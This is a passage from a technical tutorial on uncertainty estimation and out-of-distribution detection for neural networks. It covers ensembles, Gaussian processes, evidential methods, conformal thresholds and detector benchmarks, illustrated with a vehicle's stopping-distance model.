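The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant baseline but scored far worse, because it was overconfident. Its uncertainty was low across the whole map and sometimes peaked where there were measurements.

Ensembles improved only slightly on single networks in the other data sets. In well-known tests on images, an ensemble assigns about 20% more likelihood to the right answers than a single network does. For graph networks, Vieira and colleagues found gains of less than 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression. They also built two tests of distribution shift by training on loosely connected parts of a graph and testing on densely connected ones. In one test, the share of variation that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%, yet its gain over a single network stayed below 3%.

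Vieira and colleagues trace the collapse to smoothing. All the networks fit the training points, so they agree there. Each network also mixes information between neighbouring points, which prevents its predictions from changing much from one point to the next. The difference between two networks' predictions therefore stays small away from the training points too, unless some points are poorly connected to the training data. Vieira and colleagues prove a bound on this difference for predictions at the points of a graph.

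Averaging the weights of the five networks into one network generally gave worse results than a typical member. The members therefore had quite different weights but computed nearly the same function, so a developer cannot treat differences in weights as evidence of diversity. The theorem does not cover the vehicle's plain network, which does not mix neighbours. But the explanation resembles what happened in the corner, where data on two sides and a smooth continuation kept the five networks from differing much.

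### Confidence far from the data

Far from the training data, a network's structure affects its output more than the data do. A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions, so an input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a last region and stays there. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that this makes a classifier overconfident. In the last region, the difference between two classes' scores changes at a constant rate, so the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives one class a probability that approaches 1.

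If the score for "skid" exceeds the score for "no skid" by 2 at one unit of distance, the predicted probability of a skid is 88%. At five units the difference is 10 and the probability is 99.995%. The theorem holds in almost every direction for any network whose classes have different slopes on the last piece, which includes nearly every trained network. Rescaling all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only moves the effect farther out.

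The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixels have a fixed range. It also does not apply to a small gap such as the vehicle's corner. But something similar can happen to a deep ensemble's predicted variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues kept the variance positive by passing the network's second output z through log(1 + eᶻ). If z slopes downwards on the last piece, the predicted variance shrinks almost to zero as speed rises.

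Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, found a partial cure for classifiers with two classes. They put a bell curve over the weights, for example with the Laplace approximation. If the score difference then has mean m and variance v, the predicted probability is approximately the one that an ordinary network would give for a score of

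z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

On the last piece, m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to its square, so the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate and z levels off instead of increasing forever. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that this works even if only the last layer of the network is Bayesian, which keeps the computation small enough for large networks.

The confidence can still level off much too high. Suppose m grows by 4 per unit of distance. If the standard deviation of the score also grows by 4 per unit, the confidence levels off at 83%. If the standard deviation grows by only 1 per unit, the limit is 99.8%. A wider prior on the weights lowers the limit but also makes the network less confident on ordinary inputs, so the developer has to compromise.

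Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) removed this limit in a follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They added a random function whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, so z returns to zero and the classifier ends up at even odds. Developers can add this function to an already trained Bayesian network without changing its average predictions.

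In its basic form, though, the added variance depends on how far an input is from the centre of the data, not on where the data lie. Like the Mahalanobis distance, it would be larger for a slow stop on a dry floor than for the stop at 2.8 m/s in the gap. The fix is meant for inputs that are far from both the centre and the nearest data, but the vehicle's most dangerous inputs are not far from the centre.

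### Gaussian processes and the role of the prior

A *Gaussian process* puts a prior directly on functions, without going through weights. Its central ingredient is a *kernel* k(x, x′), which states how strongly the outputs at two inputs should be related. A common choice, the RBF kernel, depends only on distance:

k(x, x′) = s² · exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here s is the prior standard deviation and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly two inputs become unrelated. The posterior variance at a new input is

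k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

where K holds the kernel values between training inputs, k* holds those between the new input and the training inputs, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the uncertainty before any data, and the second is how much the data remove. Far from all the data the values in k* approach zero, and the uncertainty returns to the prior. After one exact measurement, the variance is 1% of its prior value at a tenth of a length scale, 63% at one length scale and 98% at two.

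Most people want an uncertainty estimate to behave this way, but the average prediction also returns to the prior, which matters for the vehicle. Suppose the prior is centred on a stopping distance of 1.5 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the length scale is short. At 4.5 m/s the process would predict roughly 1.5 m, give or take 1 m. The true distance is about 7.6 m, so the uncertainty is far too small even at its maximum.

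The gap is harder because the variance there depends on ℓ. If ℓ is half the range of the training data, a single exact measurement at the nearest covered point removes 94% of the prior variance for the stop at 2.8 m/s. Developers usually fit ℓ to the data, and the vehicle's data come from stops in which the wheels gripped. Stopping distance varies smoothly across those stops, so the fitted ℓ will probably be long and the process's variance will be low in the corner too.

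Computation also limits the method. With 100,000 training stops, K has 10 billion entries and takes up about 80 gigabytes.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, used Gaussian processes to test whether Bayesian networks with exact inference would be uncertain away from the data. A Bayesian network with infinitely wide layers is a Gaussian process, whose kernel depends on the network's design. They showed that with the RBF kernel, uncertainty is roughly a constant minus the density of the data. This relationship does not hold for ReLU networks, because their prior uncertainty varies with the input and their kernel does not behave like a measure of distance. In two-dimensional tests, the ReLU network's uncertainty followed the data much less closely than the RBF kernel's did. Finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave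 similar results, so the mismatch was not caused by a bad approximation.

When repeated for a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits, the exact calculation gave one ordinary test digit much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing.

More computing power cannot solve this, as a thought experiment shows. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. A few observations anywhere are enough to settle on g, which leaves no uncertainty at any input, however far from the data. That certainty is justified if g is true everywhere, but the same reasoning produces confident errors about sliding wheels if the prior left out the function that describes them.

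The designer therefore faces a trade-off between accurate predictions and high uncertainty away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted periodic data with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that assumes a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel cut the test error from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty stayed low far beyond the data. Similarly, a constant-friction law would improve predictions for the vehicle wherever friction is constant, but it would also make the network's uncertainty low in the one place where friction may change.

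*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* compared four methods on a simple curve, with training data from a limited range: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian network with variational inference, a repulsive ensemble, and a network with *conformal prediction*, which uses errors on held-out data to set the width of its intervals. Inside the training range, every method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and the choice of method made little difference. When the test included points outside that range, none of the four matched its stated coverage.

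The comparison covers one toy problem, and some methods can do better than others just beyond the data. But the result is consistent with the theory, and it suggests that a more sophisticated method will not make the intervals trustworthy in the corner.

### Evidential methods

Running five networks or sampling many sets of weights can be too slow for a vehicle that has to act in milliseconds. *Evidential* methods aim to give both kinds of uncertainty from one run of one network. For a stopping distance, the network outputs a mean and three further numbers, ν, α and β, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances. The uncertainties then follow from simple formulas:

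aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

A large ν stands for a lot of evidence about the mean, so it makes the epistemic part small.

The data do not determine ν. Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to the recorded distances, and that probability depends only on the predicted mean, α, and β(1 + ν)/ν. With the mean and α fixed, any values of β and ν that give the same β(1 + ν)/ν fit the data equally well.

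| ν | α | β (m²) | Aleatoric variance (m²) | Epistemic variance (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 99 | 2 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

Both rows describe exactly the same predictions, with a total variance of 0.01. Lack of knowledge accounts for half of that variance in the first row and almost none of it in the second. We could not tell which row is right from any number of recorded stops.

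Developers add a penalty to the loss to determine how the network splits its total uncertainty. The penalty multiplies the size of each error by 2ν + α, which discourages the network from outputting strong evidence where it makes errors. But random scatter also causes errors, and these remain however much data there is. For a fixed α and a fixed total uncertainty, the penalty falls as ν falls, so on its own it would push all the uncertainty into the epistemic part. The split that a trained network gives therefore depends on the strength of the penalty and on when training stopped. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* notes that, as a result, the epistemic part may not vanish even with unlimited data.

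For classification, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and the uncertainty is the number of classes divided by the total. This raises the same concern about what the loss rewards. In both versions, the evidence for an unfamiliar input is the network's extrapolation, since no training example corrected it there. Evidential scores may still be useful for ranking inputs if they pass a test on withheld data, but a guarantee should not treat them as a measured variance.

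### Choosing a method and finding out when it fails

For a small network such as the vehicle's, a deep ensemble is a sensible default. It takes five short training runs and also improves the predictions. A Gaussian process fitted to a few thousand of the stops is a useful check because it extrapolates differently. For a large network that would take too much compute to retrain, a Laplace approximation on the last layer is the reasonable option that needs the least compute. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is worth running on a small version of the problem to measure how much distortion a Bayesian method that needs less compute introduces. For graph networks, the results on traffic speeds favour a Gaussian process or a Bayesian network over an ensemble, but the Bayesian network only narrowly beat the constant baseline, and Vieira and colleagues had to make it smaller to train it.

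The candidates are awkward to compare because they report different quantities. *Epistemic Deep Learning* points out that Bayesian models often report mutual information while ensembles report variance, and proposes converting every method's output into a set of possible probability distributions and scoring that set. For a stopping distance, a simpler common measure is each error divided by the total standard deviation that the method predicted. Over many stops, the results should average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. In the vehicle's corner, the result for a single stop was 11.

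Several checks can expose a method that fails away from its data:

1. **Repeat the withheld-corner test with the whole method.** Train all five networks without the larger corner, then compare the rise in error with the rise in spread. If the typical error goes from 2 cm to 20 cm while the spread hardly changes, the ensemble has collapsed there.
2. **Score it against a constant.** Use the same average and spread for every stop, as Vieira and colleagues did for traffic speeds. A method that scores worse than this on the withheld corner is doing harm.
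3. **Take the disagreement out.** Keep the ensemble's average prediction but use only the average predicted variance. If the score barely changes, the disagreement contributes nothing. For graph networks, this test showed that most of the gain came from slightly better average predictions.
4. **Look at where the method is confident.** D'Angelo and Henning suggest sampling inputs with low uncertainty and comparing them with the training data. For the vehicle, the developer can draw random pairs of speed and wetness, keep those with a small spread and plot them. If the plot fills the missing corner, the uncertainty does not follow the data.
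5. **Change the arbitrary choices.** Train again with a different prior width, activation function or number of layers. If predictions on the held-out stops stay the same but the uncertainty in the corner changes a lot, that uncertainty came from the design of the network.

The fourth check needs no measurements from the corner and takes a few minutes, so there is little reason to skip it. The check is much harder with camera images, because random images look like noise and someone has to judge whether the ones that get confident predictions resemble real floors.

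If an ensemble fails the first check, multiplying its spread by ten may not be enough where the wheels slide, because that factor comes from gentler stops. In the example, the five means had a standard deviation of 0.6 cm, while the error was 90 cm.

It is therefore safest to use these methods only to shrink the known region. The developer should remove any part of the input space where the networks disagree, even if there are training stops nearby. Adding to the region still requires held-out stops or a justified physical limit, including where the networks agree.

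## Building and calibrating a detector for unfamiliar inputs

At each stop the vehicle has to decide whether to rely on its network. An *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector* makes that decision by scoring how familiar an input is and flagging the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Diers and Pigorsch (2022) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* that a system in use needs this yes-or-no answer, which a score alone does not provide.

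Researchers usually compare detectors by *AUROC*, which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a more familiar score than a randomly chosen *foreign* one, meaning one from a different distribution. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many foreign inputs. Suppose the scores of familiar and foreign inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. The detector then misses 43% of foreign inputs if its AUROC is 0.90, and 5% if its AUROC is 0.99.

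### Four common scores

When the only inputs are speed and wetness, the distance to the nearest training stop works as a score, but camera images need a different one. Suppose a camera replaces the wetness sensor, and a network classifies each image of the floor as dry, damp or wet. For an image x, the network computes internal features e(x) and uses them to compute a number f_c(x), called a *logit*, for each class c. The class probabilities are the softmax of these logits.

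| Score (higher means more familiar) | Formula | Low when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max_c exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) | No class stands out |
| Energy | log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)) | All the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance in feature space | −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c) | The features are far from every class average |
| Likelihood | log p(x) | A generative model gives the image a low density |

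Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and S is the covariance matrix of the features around those averages. A *generative model* learns to produce new examples like its training data, and many can also compute or estimate the density p(x). Disagreement among the models in an ensemble can also serve as a score.

The first two scores use the same logits but can disagree. Logits of 4, 0 and 0 give a maximum probability of 0.965 and an energy of 4.04. If all three logits rise by 10, the maximum probability stays at 0.965 and the energy rises to 14.04. The energy score can therefore flag an image that produces weak evidence for every class, even if one class scores far above the others.

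### Why foreign data can have the higher likelihood

A detector can use a generative model to estimate how probable an input is under the training distribution, then flag improbable inputs. This method can miss unfamiliar images because some generative models give them a higher likelihood than familiar ones. Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026), in *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, call this the likelihood paradox and note that it often involves simple inputs.

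Part of the explanation is the gap between density and typicality, which can affect a whole data set as well as a single odd point. Suppose familiar inputs have 100 independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and foreign inputs have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The foreign inputs lie closer to the centre, where the density is higher, so even a perfect model of the familiar data gives a typical foreign input about e^37.5 (2 × 10¹⁶) times the density of a typical familiar one. A fogged lens on the vehicle's camera could have a similar effect by reducing the contrast of every image.

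A deeper problem, described in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025), is that the probability of an input being foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) / p(x), and a model of the familiar data provides only the denominator. In the paper's simplest example, familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign data follow one of the same width centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it a very poor description of the familiar data but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, the best possible, because the foreign data lie to the right. A developer who does not know where the foreign data lie cannot make that adjustment.

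Likelihood also depends on distinctions that don't matter to the user. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a model that captures the frequency of each breed will assign a typical dog one hundredth the likelihood of a typical cat, so the dog will look less familiar.

Image models also tend to capture local pixel patterns better than the objects those patterns form. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, using a score closely related to likelihood. The score detected photographs of plants and animals from another collection reasonably well but failed badly on close-ups of textures. When they added noise to those close-ups, the model could often reconstruct them accurately, although it had never been trained on them.

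A typicality check only partly solves this, because someone has to choose which property should be typical. If each of 100 sensors reads exactly its own average, the input is unusually close to the centre, but the mean of its readings is ordinary.

### What classifier scores measure

Li and colleagues direct their main criticism at the other three scores, which come from a classifier. The Mahalanobis score measures how atypical an input's features are. Maximum probability and energy measure, roughly, how unsure the network is about the label. Neither property is the same as coming from another distribution, and Li and colleagues argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this mismatch.

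In one experiment, researchers trained a network on three classes from CIFAR-10: airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified about 95% of test images correctly, but the Mahalanobis score detected images of dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so its features for the two almost entirely overlapped.

Li and colleagues ran an *oracle* test on four networks trained on ImageNet to find out how much of this problem a better score could fix. For each network, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of images in a foreign set. The oracle therefore learned from labelled examples of the foreign data it had to detect, which a real detector never has. It still could not separate the two groups cleanly on the harder foreign sets. They call the remaining error irreducible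 for any method that uses those features. That is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better, but the result is still discouraging because the oracle had such a large advantage over any real detector.

The ordinary Mahalanobis score did much worse than the oracle, mostly because it gave weight to irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, the score's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign images to find those directions. For one of the networks, the 32 best directions for detecting one foreign set worsened detection of the other two.

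A network's uncertainty about the label is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network's confidence in any one label is low even though the photographs are familiar. Scores based on logits separated these photographs from a set of unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A network can also be confident about unfamiliar inputs. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as for real trucks.

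### Flagging wrong predictions instead

A good reply to this criticism is that a *safety case*, the documented argument that a system is safe, needs to establish where predictions are wrong, and that an input's origin matters only as a clue to that. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) made this argument in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* and proposed judging a monitor by whether it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same standard.

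Wrong predictions are also easier to define than foreign inputs. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. Anyone with the labels can count the errors at each step, but it is unclear which step made the images foreign.

Guérin and colleagues also tested whether detecting foreign inputs can adequately replace detecting errors. They used two network designs and 27 foreign data sets, containing new classes, altered images or adversarial images (designed to fool the network). Since they knew where every image came from, they could simulate a perfect detector that flagged all the foreign images and no others. Even in the tests with new classes, where every prediction on a foreign image is wrong, this detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. In the tests with altered and adversarial images,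 it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

This result shows that an unflagged prediction can be wrong. That is less of a problem for a conditional guarantee, because all the missed errors were on familiar images. The developer can estimate the rate of such errors from held-out data and include it in ε, as with the vehicle's 300,000 held-out stops. The detector is meant to exclude inputs for which no such estimate exists.

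The reply does not fix the scores either. A network that labels a dog as a cat is wrong by either standard, and the Mahalanobis score would usually miss the error. The reply identifies the right target, but we can count errors only where we know the right answers, and nobody knows them in the vehicle's missing corner, where the guarantee is weakest.

Aviation researchers therefore combine several kinds of monitor. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between checks on operating conditions, checks for unfamiliar inputs and checks for model errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking inside the network for the features its predictions normally rely on. If they are absent, the system should discard the prediction, even when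 the image looks valid and the network's confidence is high.

### When a detector can be learned

The developer has examples of familiar inputs but usually none of foreign ones. Theorists call OOD detection *learnable* from familiar examples alone if some algorithm, given enough of them, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate for every combination of familiar and foreign distributions under consideration. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that no single algorithm can do this for all possible combinations.

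They also found that when the inputs are bounded and the list of possible familiar distributions is finite, detection is learnable if and only if a *compatibility condition* holds. For each familiar distribution and any small ε, there must be a single rule that comes within ε of the lowest achievable error both on the familiar data and on every foreign distribution that might accompany them.

Overlap is the simplest way to break this condition. If some foreign inputs are identical to familiar ones, a rule must flag them to be best on foreign data and accept them to be best on familiar data, so no single rule can be best on both. Overlap in feature space has the same effect for the network that could not tell dogs from cats.

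Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection is not always learnable, even when familiar and foreign inputs never overlap. Any finite sample leaves gaps that foreign inputs might occupy. An algorithm that accepts inputs in these gaps risks missing foreign ones, but rejecting them all will flag familiar inputs too.

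Detection becomes learnable if the developer knows that every foreign input is more than some distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts an input if it is within τ of a training example and flags everything else. It never misses a foreign input, because none is that close to a training example. Its false-alarm rate falls towards zero as the training data grow. If the familiar inputs also lie in a set of known, limited size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

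### A proof for the vehicle's two inputs

For the vehicle, suppose τ is 0.01 after rescaling, which is 0.025 m/s of speed or 0.004 of wetness. We can divide the square of possible inputs into about 20,000 cells small enough that any two points in the same cell are within τ of each other. A new stop can cause a false alarm only if its cell contains no training stop. Let pᵢ be the probability that a familiar stop falls in cell i. With n training stops, the expected false-alarm rate is at most

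Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ≤ (number of cells) / (e · n)

because no term in the sum can exceed 1/(e · n). With 100,000 training stops, the limit is about 7%, however the stops are distributed. If they are spread evenly, the real rate is far lower.

The assumption about τ is false here. The missing corner touches the covered region, so some stops in the corner are arbitrarily close to familiar ones. The detector flags both example stops in the corner but accepts a thin strip along the edge that makes up about 9% of the corner. The developer can still use the rule by defining "foreign" as "more than 0.01 from any training stop", which ensures that the detector never misses a foreign stop. But the proof does not bound the network's error on stops within that distance, so the developer needs a separate bound for them.

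The method also scales badly. With ten inputs instead of two, the same argument needs about 10²⁵ cells. For images, a developer would have to measure distance in feature space, where familiar and unfamiliar images can map to the same point.

Tsakonas and colleagues offer a different kind of proof for *flow matching* models, which generate a prediction by moving a random starting point along a path. Ordinary training favours smooth, efficient paths, even for invalid inputs. Diverging Flows adds a training penalty that makes the model follow inefficient paths when the input is invalid. They prove that a path that is inefficient by at least a certain amount must also bend by at least a certain amount, and a detector can measure this bending. The proof does not establish that training has made the path inefficient for every invalid input, so a new kind of invalid input could still produce a smooth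 path and go undetected.

### Setting the threshold

Most scores come with no natural threshold. *Split conformal prediction* sets one that limits the rate of false alarms, using only familiar data. To limit false alarms to 5%:

1. Set aside 999 familiar inputs that played no part in training the network or the detector.
2. Compute a score for each, with the sign chosen so that larger means stranger, and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
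3. Use the 950th smallest as the threshold, and flag any new input with a larger score.

With n calibration scores and a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that position is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950.

If a new familiar input comes from the same distribution as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It triggers a flag only if it lands in one of the top 50, so the probability of a flag is 50/1,000, or 5%. This holds for any score and any distribution.

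That 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With one particular set of 999 inputs, the long-run rate will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. The calibration inputs must also be representative. Successive frames from a camera are nearly identical, so 999 frames from one afternoon contain much less information than 999 frames from different days.

The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but not how many foreign inputs the detector misses. A detector that ignored its input and used a random number as the score could be calibrated to the same 5% false alarm rate on familiar inputs, but it would miss 95% of foreign ones. If familiar inputs score higher than foreign ones, as can happen with scores based on likelihood, the detector could miss every foreign input.

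The miss rate can vary widely, as it did in experiments by Tsakonas and colleagues. They trained models to predict the next ten positions of a point moving along a spiral, then gave the models starting points off the spiral. They calibrated every detector with the conformal method.

| Detector | AUROC | Foreign inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 98.9% |
| Bending of the path, standard model | 0.59 | 94.5% |
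| Disagreement among three models | 0.69 | 88.8% |
| Bending of the path, Diverging Flows | 0.998 | 1.0% |

### Why most flags can be false

Even a good detector will mostly raise false alarms if foreign inputs are rare. Suppose 1 stop in 1,000 is outside the known region, and the detector flags 95% of those stops and 5% of the others. In 1,000 shifts, or 100,000 stops, the expected numbers are:

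| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 stops outside the region | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 stops inside the region | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flags (1.9%) are correct. The vehicle would brake early about five times a shift, nearly always for no reason. Staff may start to ignore the flags or raise the threshold to reduce them, which would increase the number of misses.

The detector is still useful because only about 1 in 19,000 of the stops it accepts is outside the region, compared with 1 in 1,000 of all stops. The five missed stops count against the final bound, while the false alarms only make the vehicle slower.

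To make about half of the flags correct, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% while still detecting 95% of the outside stops. The vehicle has enough held-out stops to calibrate this stricter threshold, but it will miss many more outside stops unless the score separates them extremely well from the others.

### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

In published tests, detectors range from nearly useless to nearly perfect, depending on the score, the network and the foreign data. Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks trained or evaluated on ImageNet against three foreign sets. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of the foreign ones on average. Energy and two similar scores missed more than 60%.

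Newer methods do much better on some benchmarks. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares more than a dozen scores on the ImageNet-54 benchmark. With CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, the energy score has an AUROC of 0.815 and misses 46% of foreign images when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. The best competing method reaches 0.977 and misses 10%, and the paper's own method has an AUROC of up to 0.986. Adapting CLIP to the task in a different way raises the energy score's AUROC to 0.902, so a score's result on one network is a poor predictor of its result on another.

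More elaborate training does not always improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared four training objectives for image classifiers. Cross-entropy, the standard one, gave the most consistent results on unfamiliar images, both those similar to the training data and those very different from it.

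The weather test by Tsakonas and colleagues comes closer to testing a world model. The models predicted surface temperatures six hours ahead, and the unfamiliar inputs were real temperature maps with artificial hot spots added in cold regions. Likelihood detected these maps with an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.86 for disagreement among three models and 0.99 for Diverging Flows. After calibration at a 5% false-alarm rate, Diverging Flows missed 1.6% of the altered maps. It also forecast normal weather about as accurately as the standard model. The result is impressive, but the training data for Diverging Flows included maps altered by an algorithm, which may have helped it recognise artificial changes. A test on cyclones withheld from training would be more convincing.

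### Testing without flattering foreign data

A useful test of the detector for the vehicle's floor camera needs foreign inputs that resemble familiar ones, and the developer has to check that they are foreign. Photographs of cats would easily produce a high AUROC because they look nothing like the floor.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, tested a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the unfamiliar class, and got an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's reference data for familiar inputs also included them. When he removed them and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Data withheld as the unfamiliar class must therefore be absent from the classifier's training set, the detector's reference data and the calibration set.

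Ready-made test sets have errors too. Balachandran cites earlier work reporting that, in some image collections researchers use as unfamiliar to ImageNet models, more than half the images show ImageNet classes. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes an apparent failure on a supposedly unfamiliar image that clearly shows a bottle, one of the familiar objects. The developer should look through at least the images that the detector failed to flag.

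Foreign data used to train the detector, choose its score or set its threshold should not also be used to test it. Diers and Pigorsch trained one of their detectors on photographs of food as examples of foreign images, and argued that such training carries over to unknown kinds of foreign data. Li and colleagues found that the benefit can be much more limited. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

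To avoid choosing convenient cases for the vehicle, the developer can fix a rule in advance, such as dividing the covered region into 20 blocks and repeating the withheld-corner test on each. Each time, the developer also rebuilds the detector without that block, sets the threshold from the remaining familiar stops, and counts how many withheld stops the detector misses. The result for the worst block matters more than the average. The developer should also record whether the network's predictions for the missed stops were wrong, since a missed stop with an accurate prediction does no harm. If the detector flags all 300 withheld stops in a block, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 1%, but only for stops like those.

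The developer can test the detector on the real gap without knowing any stopping distances, because the test only checks whether the detector flags each input. The developer can generate thousands of pairs of speed and wetness in the missing corner, run the detector on them and count how many it accepts. If the detector takes camera images, staff can photograph soaked, oily and freshly painted floors from a parked vehicle, without braking hard on any of them.

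## Keeping Bayesian inference from exploiting a neural likelihood or prior

When the vehicle brakes, a detector has one combination of speed and wetness to check. Bayesian inference is harder to guard because the algorithm chooses the network's inputs. To find the hidden cause of an observation, it tries many possible causes, uses the network to compute how probable each would make the observation, and favours those that give high values. Some may lie outside the training data, where the network can wrongly return a high value, and the search then settles on a wrong cause. Planners that search for good actions can exploit a model's errors in the same way.

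### Two possible floors

Suppose the vehicle's wetness sensor has failed, and the vehicle has just stopped from 2.8 m/s in 3.1 m. The algorithm has to infer the floor's wetness from this stop. To keep the arithmetic short, this example considers only a dry floor and a floor of wetness 0.35. The training data cover a dry floor at that speed, but a floor of wetness 0.35 puts the stop in the corner missing from the data. The likelihood for each floor is the probability of stopping on it between 3.0 and 3.2 m.

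| | Dry floor | Wetness 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| True likelihood | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Network's likelihood | 0.02 | 0.8 |

With the true likelihoods, the posterior probability of the wet floor is

0.05 × 0.001 / (0.05 × 0.001 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 0.003

With the network's value of 0.8 in place of 0.001, it is about 0.68.

In the corner the vehicle needs about 4.0 m, but the earlier ensemble predicted 3.1 m, so the vehicle treats strong evidence of a dry floor as evidence of a wet one. This mistake only makes the vehicle too cautious. But if the true likelihood of the evidence on a wet floor were 0.8 and the network's estimate were 0.001, the vehicle would calculate a 99.7% probability of a dry floor instead of the correct 32%.

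More observations can make the posterior more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the floor is dry but the tyres have worn, so three stops in a row end near 3.1 m. Each stop multiplies the odds of a wet floor by 0.8/0.02, or 40. After three stops, the posterior probability of a wet floor is 99.97%, although neither "wet" nor "dry" accounts for the worn tyres. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which the standard posterior concentrates on one "least bad" setting of a model as the data grow, even when no setting matches reality.

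The alternative is to treat the likelihood in the corner as unknown. Because it is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the posterior for the wet floor after one stop can be anything from 0 to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.019), or about 0.72. That range is justified, but it is so wide that it is almost no use to the vehicle. If the distance were continuous, the likelihood would be a density with no upper limit, and the range would be 0 to 1.

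Real searches have failed like this. *CombineHarvesterFlow* (2024) trained a network to imitate the likelihood in an analysis of the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies. The training examples came from an earlier search, which had hardly visited most of the parameter values that the prior allows. A new search that used the network failed "catastrophically" because nothing constrained the network's output at those values. A Gaussian process can fail in the same way. In *Parallel MCMC Without Embarrassing Failures* (2022), one fitted to the results of a search had a peak that the true posterior did not have. Reweighting the samples, a standard correction, concentrated the result on the false peak even more.

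### When real data do not look like the simulations

Where the exact likelihood is available, we can fix both failures by computing it at the points the search would visit. The problem is harder when the observation itself is unlike anything in the training data. The best evidence on this comes from *simulation-based inference*. Scientists who study epidemics or galaxies often have a simulator that turns hidden parameters into data, but no formula for the likelihood. They run the simulator many times and train a network on the results. In *neural likelihood estimation*, the network learns the likelihood and a sampling algorithm searches over the parameters, much as the vehicle would with `stopping_net`. In *neural posterior estimation*, the network takes the data and returns the posterior in one step.

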